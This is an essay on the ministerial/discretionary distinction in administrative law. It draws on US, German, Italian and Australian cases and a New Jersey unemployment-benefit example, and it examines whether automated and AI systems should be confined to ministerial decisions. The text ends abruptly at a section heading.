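# Ministerial and Discretionary Acts as a Limit on AI in Public Administration

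## Ministerial acts, discretionary acts and the kinds of system that decide

Administrative law, which governs what public officials may do and how courts check them, has long distinguished ministerial acts from discretionary ones. An act is ministerial if the law fixes its content once the official knows the facts, and discretionary if the law leaves a choice between two or more lawful outcomes. American judges were relying on the distinction by the 1830s, often to decide when a court could issue mandamus, an order requiring an official to act. More recently, several countries have used it to define which decisions a machine may make without a person.

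Recording a deed is the standard example of a ministerial act. A buyer brings a signed deed to the county recorder, who keeps the public register of land documents. Fresno County's *Why We Have a Recorder* explains that the recorder checks that the law permits the document and that it is complete, but does not decide whether it is correct or legal. The Florida Attorney General has advised that a clerk must record a properly executed deed even if the clerk finds its description of the land unintelligible. The California Code of Regulations' *Section 15369*, which confines ministerial decisions to "fixed standards or objective measurements", also lists car registrations, dog licences and marriage licences as examples. A building permit is ministerial only if the local ordinance limits the official to checking that the zoning allows the structure, that it is strong enough and that the applicant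 has paid. If the ordinance also required the building to suit the character of the street, the permit would be discretionary.

Granting a hardship waiver, by contrast, is a discretionary act. Suppose a statute provides that an agency may forgive a fee when payment would cause hardship. Two officials could study the same family's accounts and agree that payment would cause hardship, yet one could forgive the fee and the other collect it. Both could be acting lawfully, because the word "may" leaves the choice to them.

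Many offices perform both ministerial and discretionary acts. Under the Ohio Attorney General's *Opinion No. 99-014* (1999), a recorder has a ministerial duty to record documents in order of arrival and to mark each with a consecutive number and the exact time, but has reasonable discretion over the system for numbering and stamping them.

A ministerial act should be defined by the lack of a choice between outcomes, because even an act that leaves no such choice takes thought. *Ministerial and Discretionary Official Acts* (Patterson, 1922) showed that defining it as an act that takes no thought assumes an official who works like a machine: the facts and the statute go in, someone presses a lever, and the official act comes out. "Such an official never was on land or sea," Patterson wrote. Even the recorder of deeds must interpret the recording statute, read the document and apply one to the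 other. A sheriff who seizes goods to pay a debt must first find out whether the debtor owns them. Judges exercise the same judgement when those questions reach them, yet they call the official's act ministerial. Patterson described the machine to ridicule the idea, but agencies now run software that fits the description for part of their work.

### Three meanings of discretion

Lawyers commonly use "discretion" to mean choosing between lawful outcomes, deciding what an evaluative term covers, or weighing evidence to find facts. An evaluative term is a statutory term, such as "good cause" or "reasonable", whose content someone must decide before the rule can apply to anyone. Strictly speaking, only the choice between lawful outcomes is discretion.

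All three tasks appear in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024). Wilkinson, who came from Trinidad, had overstayed a tourist visa and had a seven-year-old American son with severe asthma. An immigration judge may cancel a deportation if, among other conditions, it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a spouse, parent or child who is a citizen or permanent resident. The judge first found that Wilkinson was truthful, that the asthma was serious, and that the boy had been struggling since his father's detention. The judge then applied the hardship standard to those facts and ruled that they fell short. Even when someone is eligible, the judge may still refuse relief, and Congress caps the grants at 4,000 people a year.

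Six federal appeals courts had held that they could not review the hardship step, and three had held that they could. The court in Wilkinson's case had called the step discretionary and declined to review it. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that applying a statutory standard to established facts is a question of law, which courts may review. Courts still may not review the findings of fact or the final choice. Mermelstein notes in a summary of the ruling that the review is deferential because the question is mostly factual. Since appeals courts disagreed about what a hardship standard leaves to the decision-maker, an agency's programmers are unlikely to find the answer from the statute's text alone.

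German law divides a provision into its conditions (*Tatbestand*) and its legal consequence (*Rechtsfolge*). Choice over the consequence is called *Ermessen*. Where the law prescribes the consequence, the result is a bound decision (*gebundene Entscheidung*), the continental counterpart of a ministerial act. Evaluative terms usually appear in the conditions, and German courts generally review an agency's reading of them in full because they hold that only one answer is correct, as Kamradt and Ruffert explain in *In Stark Contrast* (2023). In a few fields, the courts accept the agency's assessment if it stays within a tolerable margin, called the *Beurteilungsspielraum*. This margin covers examination marks, appraisals of civil servants, value judgements by expert bodies, and some forecasts and risk assessments. Courts allow it for examinations partly to ensure equal treatment, since the examiners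 have seen every script and the court sees only the one in dispute. Within the margin, judges look only for certain kinds of error, much as they do when they review *Ermessen*, according to Mohr Siebeck's teaching text *Unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe* (2025).

Uncertainty about facts can be mistaken for a margin of judgment. Kamradt and Ruffert describe a case in which an agency refused permits for wind turbines because of the danger to red kites, a protected bird. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that judges could rely on the agency's plausible assessment where science had no settled standard. It attributed this to the limits of present knowledge and denied that the agency had any special prerogative.

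Italian lawyers distinguish *discrezionalità amministrativa* from *discrezionalità tecnica*. Teaching slides from the University of Verona define administrative discretion as the power to choose, among several lawful courses, the one that best serves the public interest. The University of Ferrara's *Discrezionalita' amministrativa e tecnica* (2020) quotes the jurist Scoca on the method: the agency compares the other public, collective and private interests at stake in light of the main interest entrusted to it. Technical discretion means assessing a factual situation, such as how well prepared a candidate is or whether an object has cultural value. A speed camera's reading involves neither, since measurement leaves no room for assessment. The Spanish pair is *potestades discrecionales* (powers to choose) and *conceptos jurídicos indeterminados* (legal concepts without fixed content), which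 González Alonso's *La discrecionalidad y su control* treats separately.

These pairs are not exact translations of one another. Kamradt and Ruffert write that no other European system, except in a way Austria's, separates conditions from consequences as Germany's does. But according to the Verona slides, technical discretion can occur inside *attività vincolata*, the Italian bound decision. In both countries, the law may leave an agency no choice about what to do once a condition is met, but still require somebody to make a difficult judgment about whether it is met.

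### One unemployment claim, step by step

For example, a worker in New Jersey earns $800 a week for 30 weeks, quits, and claims unemployment benefit in 2026. The agency later discovers that it has paid too much. The table assumes that the agency may by law waive repayment in cases of hardship.

| Step | Work involved | Choice between lawful outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Finding facts: do the documents and records match the person? | No |
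| Earnings total | Adding up reported wages; weighing evidence if reports are missing | No |
| Weeks worked | Counting weeks above a fixed wage | No |
| "Good cause" for leaving | Finding out why the claimant quit, then giving content to an evaluative term | No, though readings differ |
| Waiver of the overpayment | Giving content to "hardship", then choosing whether to waive | Yes |

The figures follow from the New Jersey Division of Unemployment Insurance's *How we calculate benefits*. A claimant qualifies by earning at least $310 a week for at least 20 weeks, or $15,500 in total, during the base year, a set period before the claim. The weekly benefit is 60% of the average weekly wage, up to $905, so this claimant would get $480. The maximum total is $12,480, which is the weekly benefit times the number of weeks worked, up to 26. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of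 State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) lists comparable tests for the other states, with different inputs. Washington, for example, requires 680 hours of work. Even the arithmetic depends on correct facts. If an employer failed to report wages, the claimant must ask for a review and supply pay stubs, and an official must decide what the stubs prove.

Good cause is harder to determine. Every state disqualifies people who quit without it, the U.S. Department of Labor reports, but the definition varies from state to state. New Jersey's statute contains no definition, according to an opinion from the New Jersey Courts. The New Jersey Administrative Code supplies one, under which the reason must relate directly to the job and be "so compelling as to give the individual no choice but to leave". This settles some cases. A claimant who quit to live nearer a sick parent, for example, is disqualified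 because the reason, though good, was personal. But the definition does not settle whether a cut in hours or a supervisor's shouting is compelling enough, because it replaces one evaluative term with another. The whole $12,480 depends on the answer, since a claimant without good cause is disqualified until they have worked eight weeks in new employment and earned ten times the weekly benefit, here $4,800.

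On any definition, the waiver is discretionary and the first three steps are ministerial, at least while the records are in order. The definitions differ on good cause. A German lawyer would call the decision bound, because the law requires payment once someone has settled that the claimant had good cause and the other conditions hold. Under California's test of fixed standards or objective measurements, the decision would not be ministerial.

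### How each kind of system reaches an answer

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. A programmer turns the statute into tests on database fields. For example, a claimant qualifies if the number of weeks with wages of $310 or more is at least 20, and the weekly benefit is the smaller of $905 and 0.6 times the average wage. The software runs the tests in order, and the same input gives the same output. Anyone who can read the code can trace a result to the line that produced it. The system cannot handle "good cause" until somebody has turned the term into something testable, such as a list of accepted reasons or a yes-or-no field that an official has already filled in. If the programmer misread the statute, the mistake recurs in every claim to which that line of code applies.

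A statistical model predicts or scores from patterns in past data. Developers might collect several years of claims and mark those that proved fraudulent. A fitting procedure then sets a numerical weight for each feature of a claim, so that the model's predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. Logistic regression, a common and simple type of model, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. The agency picks a threshold, say 0.8, and acts on claims that score above it. The score estimates how likely an outcome is, given how similar cases turned out. The weights need not correspond to any condition in the statute, and a claimant can meet every legal condition and still get a high fraud score.

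A language model is an AI system that can read a rule and a case file and write an answer. It breaks text into short units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. Training on a large body of writing sets the model's internal weights, and further training makes it better at following instructions and working through problems. An agency could give it the New Jersey regulation, the claimant's statement and the employer's reply, and the model would write a conclusion, usually with reasons, one token at a time. Nobody has to list the acceptable reasons for quitting beforehand. The software often picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different conclusions. An agency can turn off most of that randomness, but rewording the file may still change the result. The written reasons may not match the computation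 that led to the conclusion. Agencies can also combine systems, for instance by having a language model extract wages from pay stubs and pass them to a rule-based calculator.

### Full automation and human sign-off

Any of these systems can run with full automation or with human sign-off. Under full automation, a decision takes effect without a person approving that case, though people may have written the rules and may audit samples or hear appeals. Under human sign-off, the system proposes a decision and an official formally makes it. In the New Jersey example, a fully automated system would send the refusal as soon as it classed the resignation as lacking good cause. With sign-off, the refusal would wait for an official, who might reread the whole file or click "approve" after a few seconds. Both would count as sign-off, so the label is a poor guide to how much the official contributed.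 The distinction between full automation and sign-off still matters legally, because German and Finnish statutes apply their limits to full automation.

For rule-based software, the legal line between ministerial and discretionary acts roughly matched the technical limit. The software could compute what the law fixed, but a person had to decide what an evaluative term meant or make a choice, either beforehand or in the individual case. A language model will produce an answer on good cause and on the waiver, just as it will on the number of weeks worked. This raises the questions of whether the legal line marks what an agency can safely automate, and whether it still holds when a language model does the interpreting. The answers depend largely on whether, at the good-cause step, a model that reads "so compelling" one way rather than another is applying the law or making a choice that the law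 left to an official.

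## What courts have used the distinction for

American courts have long asked whether an official who reads a statute one way rather than another is applying the law or making a choice. They have usually asked this to determine when a court could order an official to act, when an injured person could recover damages, or, in California, when a project needed an environmental study. They have rarely asked it to determine who was fit to decide. The rules on delegating a power come closest to the question of what AI may decide.

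### Ordering an official to act

In 1801 President John Adams signed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace for the District of Columbia, and the Secretary of State sealed it. Nobody delivered it before Adams left office, and the next Secretary, James Madison, withheld it. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Marbury had a right to the commission. Appointing him had been Adams's free choice, but after the signature the Secretary had only to follow "a precise course accurately marked out by law". Mandamus was therefore the right remedy. The Court did not grant it, because it also held that Congress could not let Marbury begin such a case in the Supreme Court.

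Chief Justice Marshall tied the remedy to the nature of the act, not to the official's rank. If the law entitled someone to a copy of a public record for ten cents, a court could order a cabinet secretary to supply it as readily as it could order a clerk. Yet Marshall also described sealing the commission as an act the law "enjoins on a particular officer", so the law specified who had to do it even though the Secretary had no choice about what to do.

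A ministerial step can come at the end of a process that required judgement. Amos Kendall, the Postmaster General, cancelled credits that his predecessor had allowed to a group of mail contractors. Congress told the Solicitor of the Treasury to settle the contractors' claims according to equity, and told Kendall to credit whatever sum the Solicitor found due. The award came to $161,563.89 after deductions. Kendall withheld $39,462.43 of it because he thought the Solicitor had gone beyond what Congress had referred to him. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to credit the rest. Kendall's task was like that of a clerk entering a judge's order in the minutes. A calculator could have done it, but the amount the contractors received had depended on the Solicitor's judgement.

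An official can be required to act and still have discretion about how to do it. In 1867 Mississippi asked for an order stopping President Andrew Johnson from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts, which placed ten Southern states under military command. Congress had passed the acts over Johnson's veto, so the state's lawyers argued that he had no discretion left and that his duty was ministerial. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *State of Mississippi v. Johnson*, defining a ministerial duty as "a simple, definite duty, arising under conditions admitted or proved to exist". Johnson's duty did not fit because he still had to choose the generals and decide how many troops would be sufficient. The definition also applies only once the facts are settled, and establishing them is often the hardest part of a benefit claim. A federal court later quoted *Mississippi v. Johnson* when it called a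 court clerk's duty to issue a subpoena "quintessentially ministerial".

Courts apply much the same limit today when someone sues an agency for doing nothing. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group sued to make the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, protect parts of Utah from off-road vehicles. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's (ELR) summary of the case, the group lost because the statute set a mandatory goal but left the bureau to decide how to achieve it. Justice Scalia's opinion traced the limit to mandamus and allowed courts to compel only a specific step that the law requires.

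When an official has a choice, a court can still order the official to make it. For example, a court could order an agency to rule on a hardship waiver it had ignored for a year, but not to grant the waiver. This limit is meant to keep judges from running government departments. The courts did not base any of these decisions on how likely the official was to get the answer right.

### Liability for mistakes

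Judges also used the distinction to decide when an official should pay for harm. Under the traditional rule, an official could be personally liable for carelessly performing a ministerial duty, but often not for making a poor discretionary decision. The usual justification is that officials who fear a lawsuit over every hard decision will decide timidly. Georgia's constitution still follows this pattern. People may sue officials for negligence in ministerial duties but must show malice or intent to injure if the duty was discretionary, subject to exceptions made by the legislature.

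In federal civil rights suits, officials who perform discretionary functions have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. The Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that, for this purpose, a law creates only discretionary authority if it does not specify the precise action the official must take, so few duties are ministerial under that test. Officials later raised immunity as a defense in the litigation over Michigan's automated fraud findings.

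People harmed by a federal employee's ordinary negligence now usually sue the United States itself. The main authority on discretion in such claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). In May 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old boy, was given a dose of oral polio vaccine. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages for government employees' negligence but excludes claims based on a "discretionary function".

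The Court set out a test with two steps:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do, the exclusion does not apply and the claim can proceed.
2. If there was a choice, was it one that Congress meant to protect? The exclusion covers only decisions based on public policy, because Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing policy through damages claims.

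The regulations required the licensing agency to receive the manufacturer's safety data before issuing a licence. The family alleged that the agency had issued a licence without the data, and the exclusion did not bar that claim. They also alleged that the vaccine had failed the safety standards. If officials had examined the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it passed, the outcome depended on whether judging compliance involved policy or only science. The Court left that question to the trial judge.

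The second step excludes much of what people ordinarily call judgement. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which concerned federal supervision of a struggling savings institution, the U.S. Supreme Court held that day-to-day management, like planning, can be a discretionary function. But it added that the protection does not cover crashes that officials cause while driving on government business. Driving takes constant discretion, but the driver's decisions have nothing to do with regulatory policy. A benefits examiner who decides whether a bundle of pay stubs proves 20 weeks of work is in a similar position, because the task needs care and judgement but does not involve policy.

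### Environmental review of permits in California

California's Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires environmental review of projects that need a discretionary approval and exempts those that need only a ministerial one. The exemption exists because an official who must give a permit to every applicant who meets fixed standards cannot use the findings of a traffic or wildlife study to refuse or change a project. In *Friends of Westwood v. City of Los Angeles* (1987), a state appeals court therefore asked whether the city could have reshaped an office tower in response to environmental concerns. The city had treated the building permit as ministerial, but the court found that city staff had that power and required review.

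In *Protecting Our Water and Environmental Resources v. County of Stanislaus* (2020), the California Supreme Court reviewed a county's practice of classing nearly all its permits for new water wells as ministerial. One of the standards the county applied required an "adequate" distance between a well and any source of contamination. The standards listed distances that would normally be adequate, but let officials require more or accept less depending on local conditions. The court held that the county could not class all the permits as ministerial, because some would require officials to judge what distance was adequate. It also refused to class all of them as discretionary, so this one word was enough to make the classification depend on the individual well.

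Legislatures can change which acts are ministerial by rewriting the standards. Since 2017 California has required cities to approve certain housing projects ministerially if they meet "objective" standards, defined as involving "no personal or subjective judgment by a public official". The legislature wanted housing built faster. Such standards are also easier for a computer to check, and some agencies now use AI to check plans, but that was not the legislature's reason for adopting them. It could have kept the same standards and still required environmental review.

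### Passing a power to someone else

Subdelegation law directly addresses who may decide. Traditionally, an official given a discretionary power by law must exercise it personally, but may have someone else carry out the ministerial work. Similarly, in the private law of agency, an agent hired for their judgement cannot delegate that judgement to someone else without the client's consent.

Modern government could not function if ministers and agency heads had to make every decision themselves, so courts have relaxed the rule for subordinates. English judges did so in *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943) by treating a civil servant's decision as the minister's own. American courts generally presume that Congress allows a federal official to delegate to subordinates unless the statute indicates otherwise. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the statute allowed only the Attorney General,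 or an Assistant Attorney General specially designated by the Attorney General, to approve wiretap applications. The Attorney General's executive assistant had approved one, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the resulting evidence. It did not matter whether the assistant had judged the application well, because Congress had wanted a senior, politically accountable person to make the decision.

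Courts presume that an agency may not delegate its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has authorized it. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court struck down Federal Communications Commission rules that let state regulators decide when new telephone companies needed access to established companies' networks, because Congress had given that decision to the commission. The court reasoned that delegation to outsiders blurs accountability and that outsiders may not share the agency's outlook. An agency may still use outsiders to supply facts or advice, but the court warned that it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice. Human sign-off may therefore be insufficient if an official has the formal power to refuse a contractor's recommendations but approves them all.

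Congress used a related idea to limit outsourcing. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers the exercise of discretion in applying government authority. It normally leaves out gathering information, giving advice, and work that is "primarily ministerial and internal in nature", such as mail operations and cafeterias. A 2011 White House procurement policy letter set a test for discretion that is close to the definition of a discretionary act. Under that test, a function is inherently governmental if it commits the government to one of two or more possible courses of action, unless existing policy already limits the choices and officials keep meaningful oversight.

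These rules were not written with software in mind, and how they apply to it is unclear. If a program is a tool, like a calculator, the official who uses it has delegated nothing. If a company designs the program and the official never examines the basis for its output, the arrangement resembles a delegation to the company. On either view, subdelegation law protects the legislature's choice of a responsible decision-maker, so if the law required a particular person to decide, using a more accurate program instead would not satisfy it.

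### Whether interpreting a statute makes an act discretionary

All four uses depend on what counts as discretion, and judges have long disagreed about whether interpreting the law counts. On 3 March 1837 Congress passed an act giving pensions to the widows of naval officers and a resolution granting a pension and back payments to one widow, Susan Decatur. The Attorney General advised that she could take either but not both. She took the general pension under protest and sued for what the resolution granted, which her petition put at $18,597.

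A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused mandamus in *Decatur v. Paulding* (1840). Chief Justice Taney listed the questions the Secretary of the Navy would have had to decide: whether to reopen his predecessor's refusal, whether the two enactments gave one pension or two, whether "half-pay" meant half of basic pay or half of pay plus allowances, and whether the pension fund could meet every claim on it and, if not, how to divide the money. Taney wrote that a department head "must exercise his judgment in expounding the laws", and that a court could not control that judgement through mandamus.

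Justice McLean, with Justice Story's agreement, would also have refused the order, but he rejected this reasoning. He wrote that the resolution "admits of the exercise of no discretion", because the law fixed the amount of the pension. McLean had a point. On Taney's list, dividing a fund that was too small comes closest to a choice between lawful outcomes. The meaning of "half-pay" was a legal question, and Taney accepted that a court deciding it in a suitable case would not have to adopt the department's answer. Taney feared that a court order recalculating half-pay for one widow could throw the whole pension system into confusion.

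The U.S. Supreme Court followed the same approach in *United States ex rel. Miller v. Raum* (1890). The Secretary of the Interior had told the Commissioner of Pensions to increase a pension but had left him to interpret a statute. The Court would not order the Commissioner to interpret it differently.

Ten years later it ordered an official to pay even though he had interpreted the statute as not requiring payment. In the 1870s Charles Evans had laid pavements in Washington, D.C., and was owed more than $20,000. The city withheld the certificates recording the debt, which then stayed in the federal Treasurer's office for about sixteen years. Evans's successors sued, won, and in 1890 received the money with interest at 3.65%. In 1894 Congress directed the Treasurer to pay a further 2.35% on all such certificates "redeemed by him". The Treasurer refused, saying that he had paid a court judgment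 and had never redeemed the certificates.

In *Roberts v. United States* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Treasurer's excuse because paying a judgment based on the certificates was a way of redeeming them. "Every statute to some extent requires construction by the public officer," the Court observed, but that did not make every duty discretionary. Otherwise, any official could defeat mandamus by saying that the duty required reading a statute, however plain its words. The Court distinguished an earlier pension case in which the official had to work out how several acts of Congress affected one another, whereas the Treasurer had to read only one act, which was addressed to him.

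The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilbur v. United States ex rel. Kadrie* (1930) turned the distinction into a general test. An 1889 act created a fund from the sale of Chippewa land in Minnesota and required most of the interest to be paid to the Chippewa each year in equal shares. Sarah Kadrie, whose mother was a member of the tribe, had left the tribal community before her nine children were born. In 1919 the Interior Department's solicitor read the act like a private trust for the original members and their descendants, so the children could share in the payments. In 1927 another solicitor read it as creating a tribal fund for current members, and the Secretary of the Interior removed the children from the rolls.

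The Court refused to order their reinstatement. It held that mandamus is available if a duty is "free from doubt and equivalent to a positive command", but not if the duty depends on a statute whose meaning or application is doubtful. Of the questions the Secretary had faced, the Court found that the tribe clearly still existed, since Congress had repeatedly recognised it. But it found that whether the fund belonged to the tribe, and whether only members could share in it, were uncertain enough to require judgement. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed mandamus in *Work v. United States ex rel. Lynn* (1924) to compel payments to the guardian of a member of the Osage tribe, because the duty was plain despite the statute's loose drafting.

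Under these cases, an act can be ministerial even if the official must interpret a statute, as long as the answer is plain. But "discretion" here covers more than a choice between lawful outcomes. The Kadrie children either had a legal right to the money or did not, and at least one of the two solicitors was wrong. The Court called the decision discretionary because the law was unclear and it did not want to resolve the point through mandamus. Later courts have sometimes been willing to resolve such points. In *13th Regional Corporation v. Department of the Interior* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that doubt about a statute's meaning need not rule out mandamus if the statute, once interpreted by a court, imposes a definite duty. On that approach, a duty can become ministerial when a judge settles what the statute means.

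*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) partly supports the view that interpretation is not a choice. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), federal courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. An agency could lawfully choose between two reasonable readings, which made interpretation look discretionary. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that every statute has a "single, best meaning" for judges to find. It quoted Taney's remark in *Decatur* that courts need not adopt a department's reading. If that is right, an official who picks a different reading has made a legal error. German courts take a similar view of most evaluative terms.

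*Loper Bright* does not make all interpretation ministerial. A statute's one best meaning can still be far from plain, and under *Kadrie* a doubtful duty is not ministerial. *Loper Bright* also recognises that Congress sometimes gives an agency leeway, and that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can do this. Somebody must therefore interpret each evaluative term to determine whether it gives the agency a choice. The decision concerns federal courts reviewing federal agencies, so it does not govern how New Jersey's courts treat a state agency's reading of "good cause".

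### A difference of degree

Judges have often admitted that the line is hard to apply. Marshall thought the rule easy to state but expected difficulty "in applying the rule to particular cases". In *Roberts*, the Court said that the earlier pension case had required judgement "to such an extent" that the act was no longer ministerial. In *Ham v. County of Los Angeles* (1920), a California appeals court said it could hardly imagine an official act that left no discretion in how to perform it, "even if it involved only the driving of a nail".

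The distinction is useful even though the line is blurred. The argument in *Roberts* was largely that if any trace of interpretation made a duty discretionary, officials could ignore plain commands and courts could do nothing about it. Some cases are also clear. Taney recalled in *Decatur* that the justices in *Kendall* had disagreed about whether the lower court had the power to issue mandamus, but had all agreed that crediting the contractors was ministerial.

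A blurred line causes more trouble for an agency that wants to automate than for a court. A court classifies one act at a time, after the event and with the facts in front of it. An agency has to classify its decisions before the claims arrive, so a mistake affects every claim of that type. Stanislaus County made this kind of mistake without any software when it put nearly all its well permits in one class. An agency could reduce the risk by automating only the clear cases and sending the rest to an official, but it would need a reliable way to recognise the doubtful ones.

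Case law can help an agency identify where the law leaves a choice, who is supposed to make it, and what remedy a person has if the decision is wrong. It contains almost no evidence about how often people or machines get particular acts right. *Roberts* shows that a ministerial act is not necessarily easy. The Treasurer misread a duty that the Court considered plain, and Marie Valentine, who by then owned the claim, had to go through three courts to be paid. In *Kadrie*, two government lawyers studied the same act and reached opposite answers. A language model could have offered another opinion, perhaps a better one, but the Secretary would still have been responsible for the payments because Congress had assigned him that duty.

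## Arguments for and against confining machines to ministerial acts

In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an Australian government advisory body, applied the distinction to software, a use that the judges had not considered. Its report, described in *Computer says no* (2017), covered which decisions suit automation and how agencies can avoid or correct errors. One of its 27 principles was that "expert systems should not automate the exercise" of discretion. Expert systems were rule-based software that applied a specialist's knowledge. The Council allowed software to help an official exercise discretion if it did not steer the official towards a particular result. The principles led to a 2007 guide for Australian agencies, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) is a later edition of that guide. Several legislatures elsewhere have adopted similar limits.

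### The case for the limit

One argument for this limit is that somebody must be able to answer for a choice. In *The Future of Administrative Discretions* (2023), Perry, a judge of Australia's Federal Court, repeated the Council's 2004 warning. She pointed out that ministers remain accountable to Parliament even though a departmental officer usually makes the decision. If the statute names the minister, members of Parliament can ask the minister why a family had to repay the money.

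McCann (2023) writes in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that Canadian legislatures often leave a law's meaning open so that caseworkers can develop it as they deal with the people affected. The people who buy and design software do not see how the law affects those people, and front-line staff may stop feeling responsible for what the software produces. McCann concludes that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion, so the people and procedures around it must. Issuing a dog licence in Vancouver requires no discretion, because the city gives one to any owner who supplies the information and the fee. McCann argues that deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle does require it.

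This argument concerns responsibility, so more capable software would not answer it. But it does not follow that an official must decide every case. A minister who chose a system's criteria, published them and defended them in Parliament would also be accountable for that choice.

A second argument for confinement is that each case deserves consideration on its merits. Perry quotes the High Court of Australia, which described discretion as a process in which no single consideration, and no combination of considerations, necessarily determines the result. Rule-based software cannot meet that description, because its code sets out combinations of considerations that determine the result.

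Citron, an American law professor, used the legal distinction between rules and standards in *Technological Due Process* (2008). A rule, such as New Jersey's 20-week work test, fixes the result in advance. A standard, such as "good cause", requires someone to decide after the facts are known. Because rule-based software can apply only rules, Citron warned that agencies would come to prefer policies made of simple questions and answers, even when there were strong reasons for a more nuanced approach. Citron cites a legal services worker who said that technology specialists in Massachusetts had dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be hard and expensive to automate.

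This argument is weaker against language models, because a model can respond to a fact in the claimant's account that no programmer foresaw. The agency would still have to show that the model gives such facts proper weight.

The third argument is that machines lack empathy. Perry lists mercy and compassion among the qualities that discretion can accommodate and machines lack, and gives an example from the film *Eye in the Sky*. British and American authorities may lawfully order a drone strike that will probably kill a girl selling bread nearby. An agent on the ground bribes another child to buy her last loaves, hoping that she will leave in time. The agent looks for a better result than the law requires and finds an option that was not among the existing choices.

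In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, Ponce Solé (2024) proposes a legal *reserva de humanidad*, or reserve of humanity, under which machines could support an official who exercises discretion but could not replace the official. Ponce Solé argues that rule-based software makes discretion rigid, and that statistical systems lack empathy and cannot make abductive inferences (inferring the likeliest explanation from incomplete evidence). For example, a caseworker might notice that a claimant quit a job in the week a child changed schools, suspect that the family had fled a violent home, and ask. Ponce Solé bases the proposal on the precautionary principle and on the technology as it stood in early 2024.

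The empathy argument only partly fits the legal distinction between ministerial and discretionary acts. An official needs to understand people to establish why a claimant quit a job, even if the law then leaves no choice about the decision. Sympathy cannot then change the result, even for the New Jersey worker who quit to live nearer a sick parent. Ponce Solé's example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov was judging a question of fact, so the example supports having people check machines in ministerial acts as much as in discretionary ones.

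Claims about what machines cannot do also go out of date quickly. In February 2023 Perry asked a chatbot for a biography of the judge and got the wrong city, the wrong year of appointment and a case that another court had decided. Language models have improved greatly since then, so anyone who claims they cannot form a hypothesis or notice distress needs recent evidence.

### Discretion moves to the designer

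Critics reply that software still contains discretionary choices when machines are confined to ministerial acts. The Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that system analysts and software designers were replacing caseworkers as the key decision-makers in large automated agencies. Goldsmith and Yang, in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), count them among the scholars who expected computers to curtail officials' discretion. Others expected better information to give officials more room for judgement. Goldsmith and Yang find evidence for both views and argue that AI redistributes discretion within an organisation. The redistribution can be hard to see. In a Dutch study of subsidies that they cite, the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion the workers had used.

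Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), calls the change an "anticipation" of discretion. Suppose a hospital authority automates its waiting list. A doctor or manager used to compare patients one by one. Now somebody must decide how much weight the software gives to age, severity of illness and other relevant factors. The authority makes the same kind of choice as before, but makes it once, before it knows who the patients are.

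Ferrari Zumbini, a professor of administrative law in Naples, also describes a town that hires a private company to write an algorithm for planning bus routes. The program could aim for shorter journeys, lower costs, wider coverage or a balance between passengers and residents. Moving a stop by 900 metres might improve the network but make the service worse for some people. Suppose one plan saves the average passenger three minutes and moves that stop, while another saves one minute and moves nothing. The travel data cannot show which is better, because that depends on how much the town values keeping the stop where it is. If the company delivers only one plan, its technicians have made that choice for the town, perhaps without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town ask for several plans based on different weightings and choose among them.

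Even software confined to ministerial acts can change the law. Citron found that programmers routinely alter the substance of rules when they translate them into code, although they have neither the authority nor the policy expertise to make new rules. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes most of the wrong rules coded into public benefits systems to mistakes or inattention.

Defenders of the limit can answer that these two problems need different remedies. If a programmer codes the work test as 21 weeks instead of 20, an auditor can prove the error by comparing the code with the statute. But the law allows more than one answer on how much weight a hospital should give to age, so an auditor cannot prove the chosen weight wrong in the same way. Someone with authority has to choose it, preferably in public.

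This does not mean that an agency must never settle such choices in advance, since agencies did so long before they had software. Perry notes that departments commonly guide discretion with published policies, partly to keep decisions consistent, and Ferrari Zumbini compares anticipation with older case law on setting criteria beforehand. But an official can usually depart from a guideline when a case is unusual, whereas software that applies its weights without exception may fetter the agency's discretion. The objection therefore shows that the legal line is not enough on its own. An agency also needs to control who makes the design choices and how unusual cases leave the system.

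### Human discretion is inconsistent

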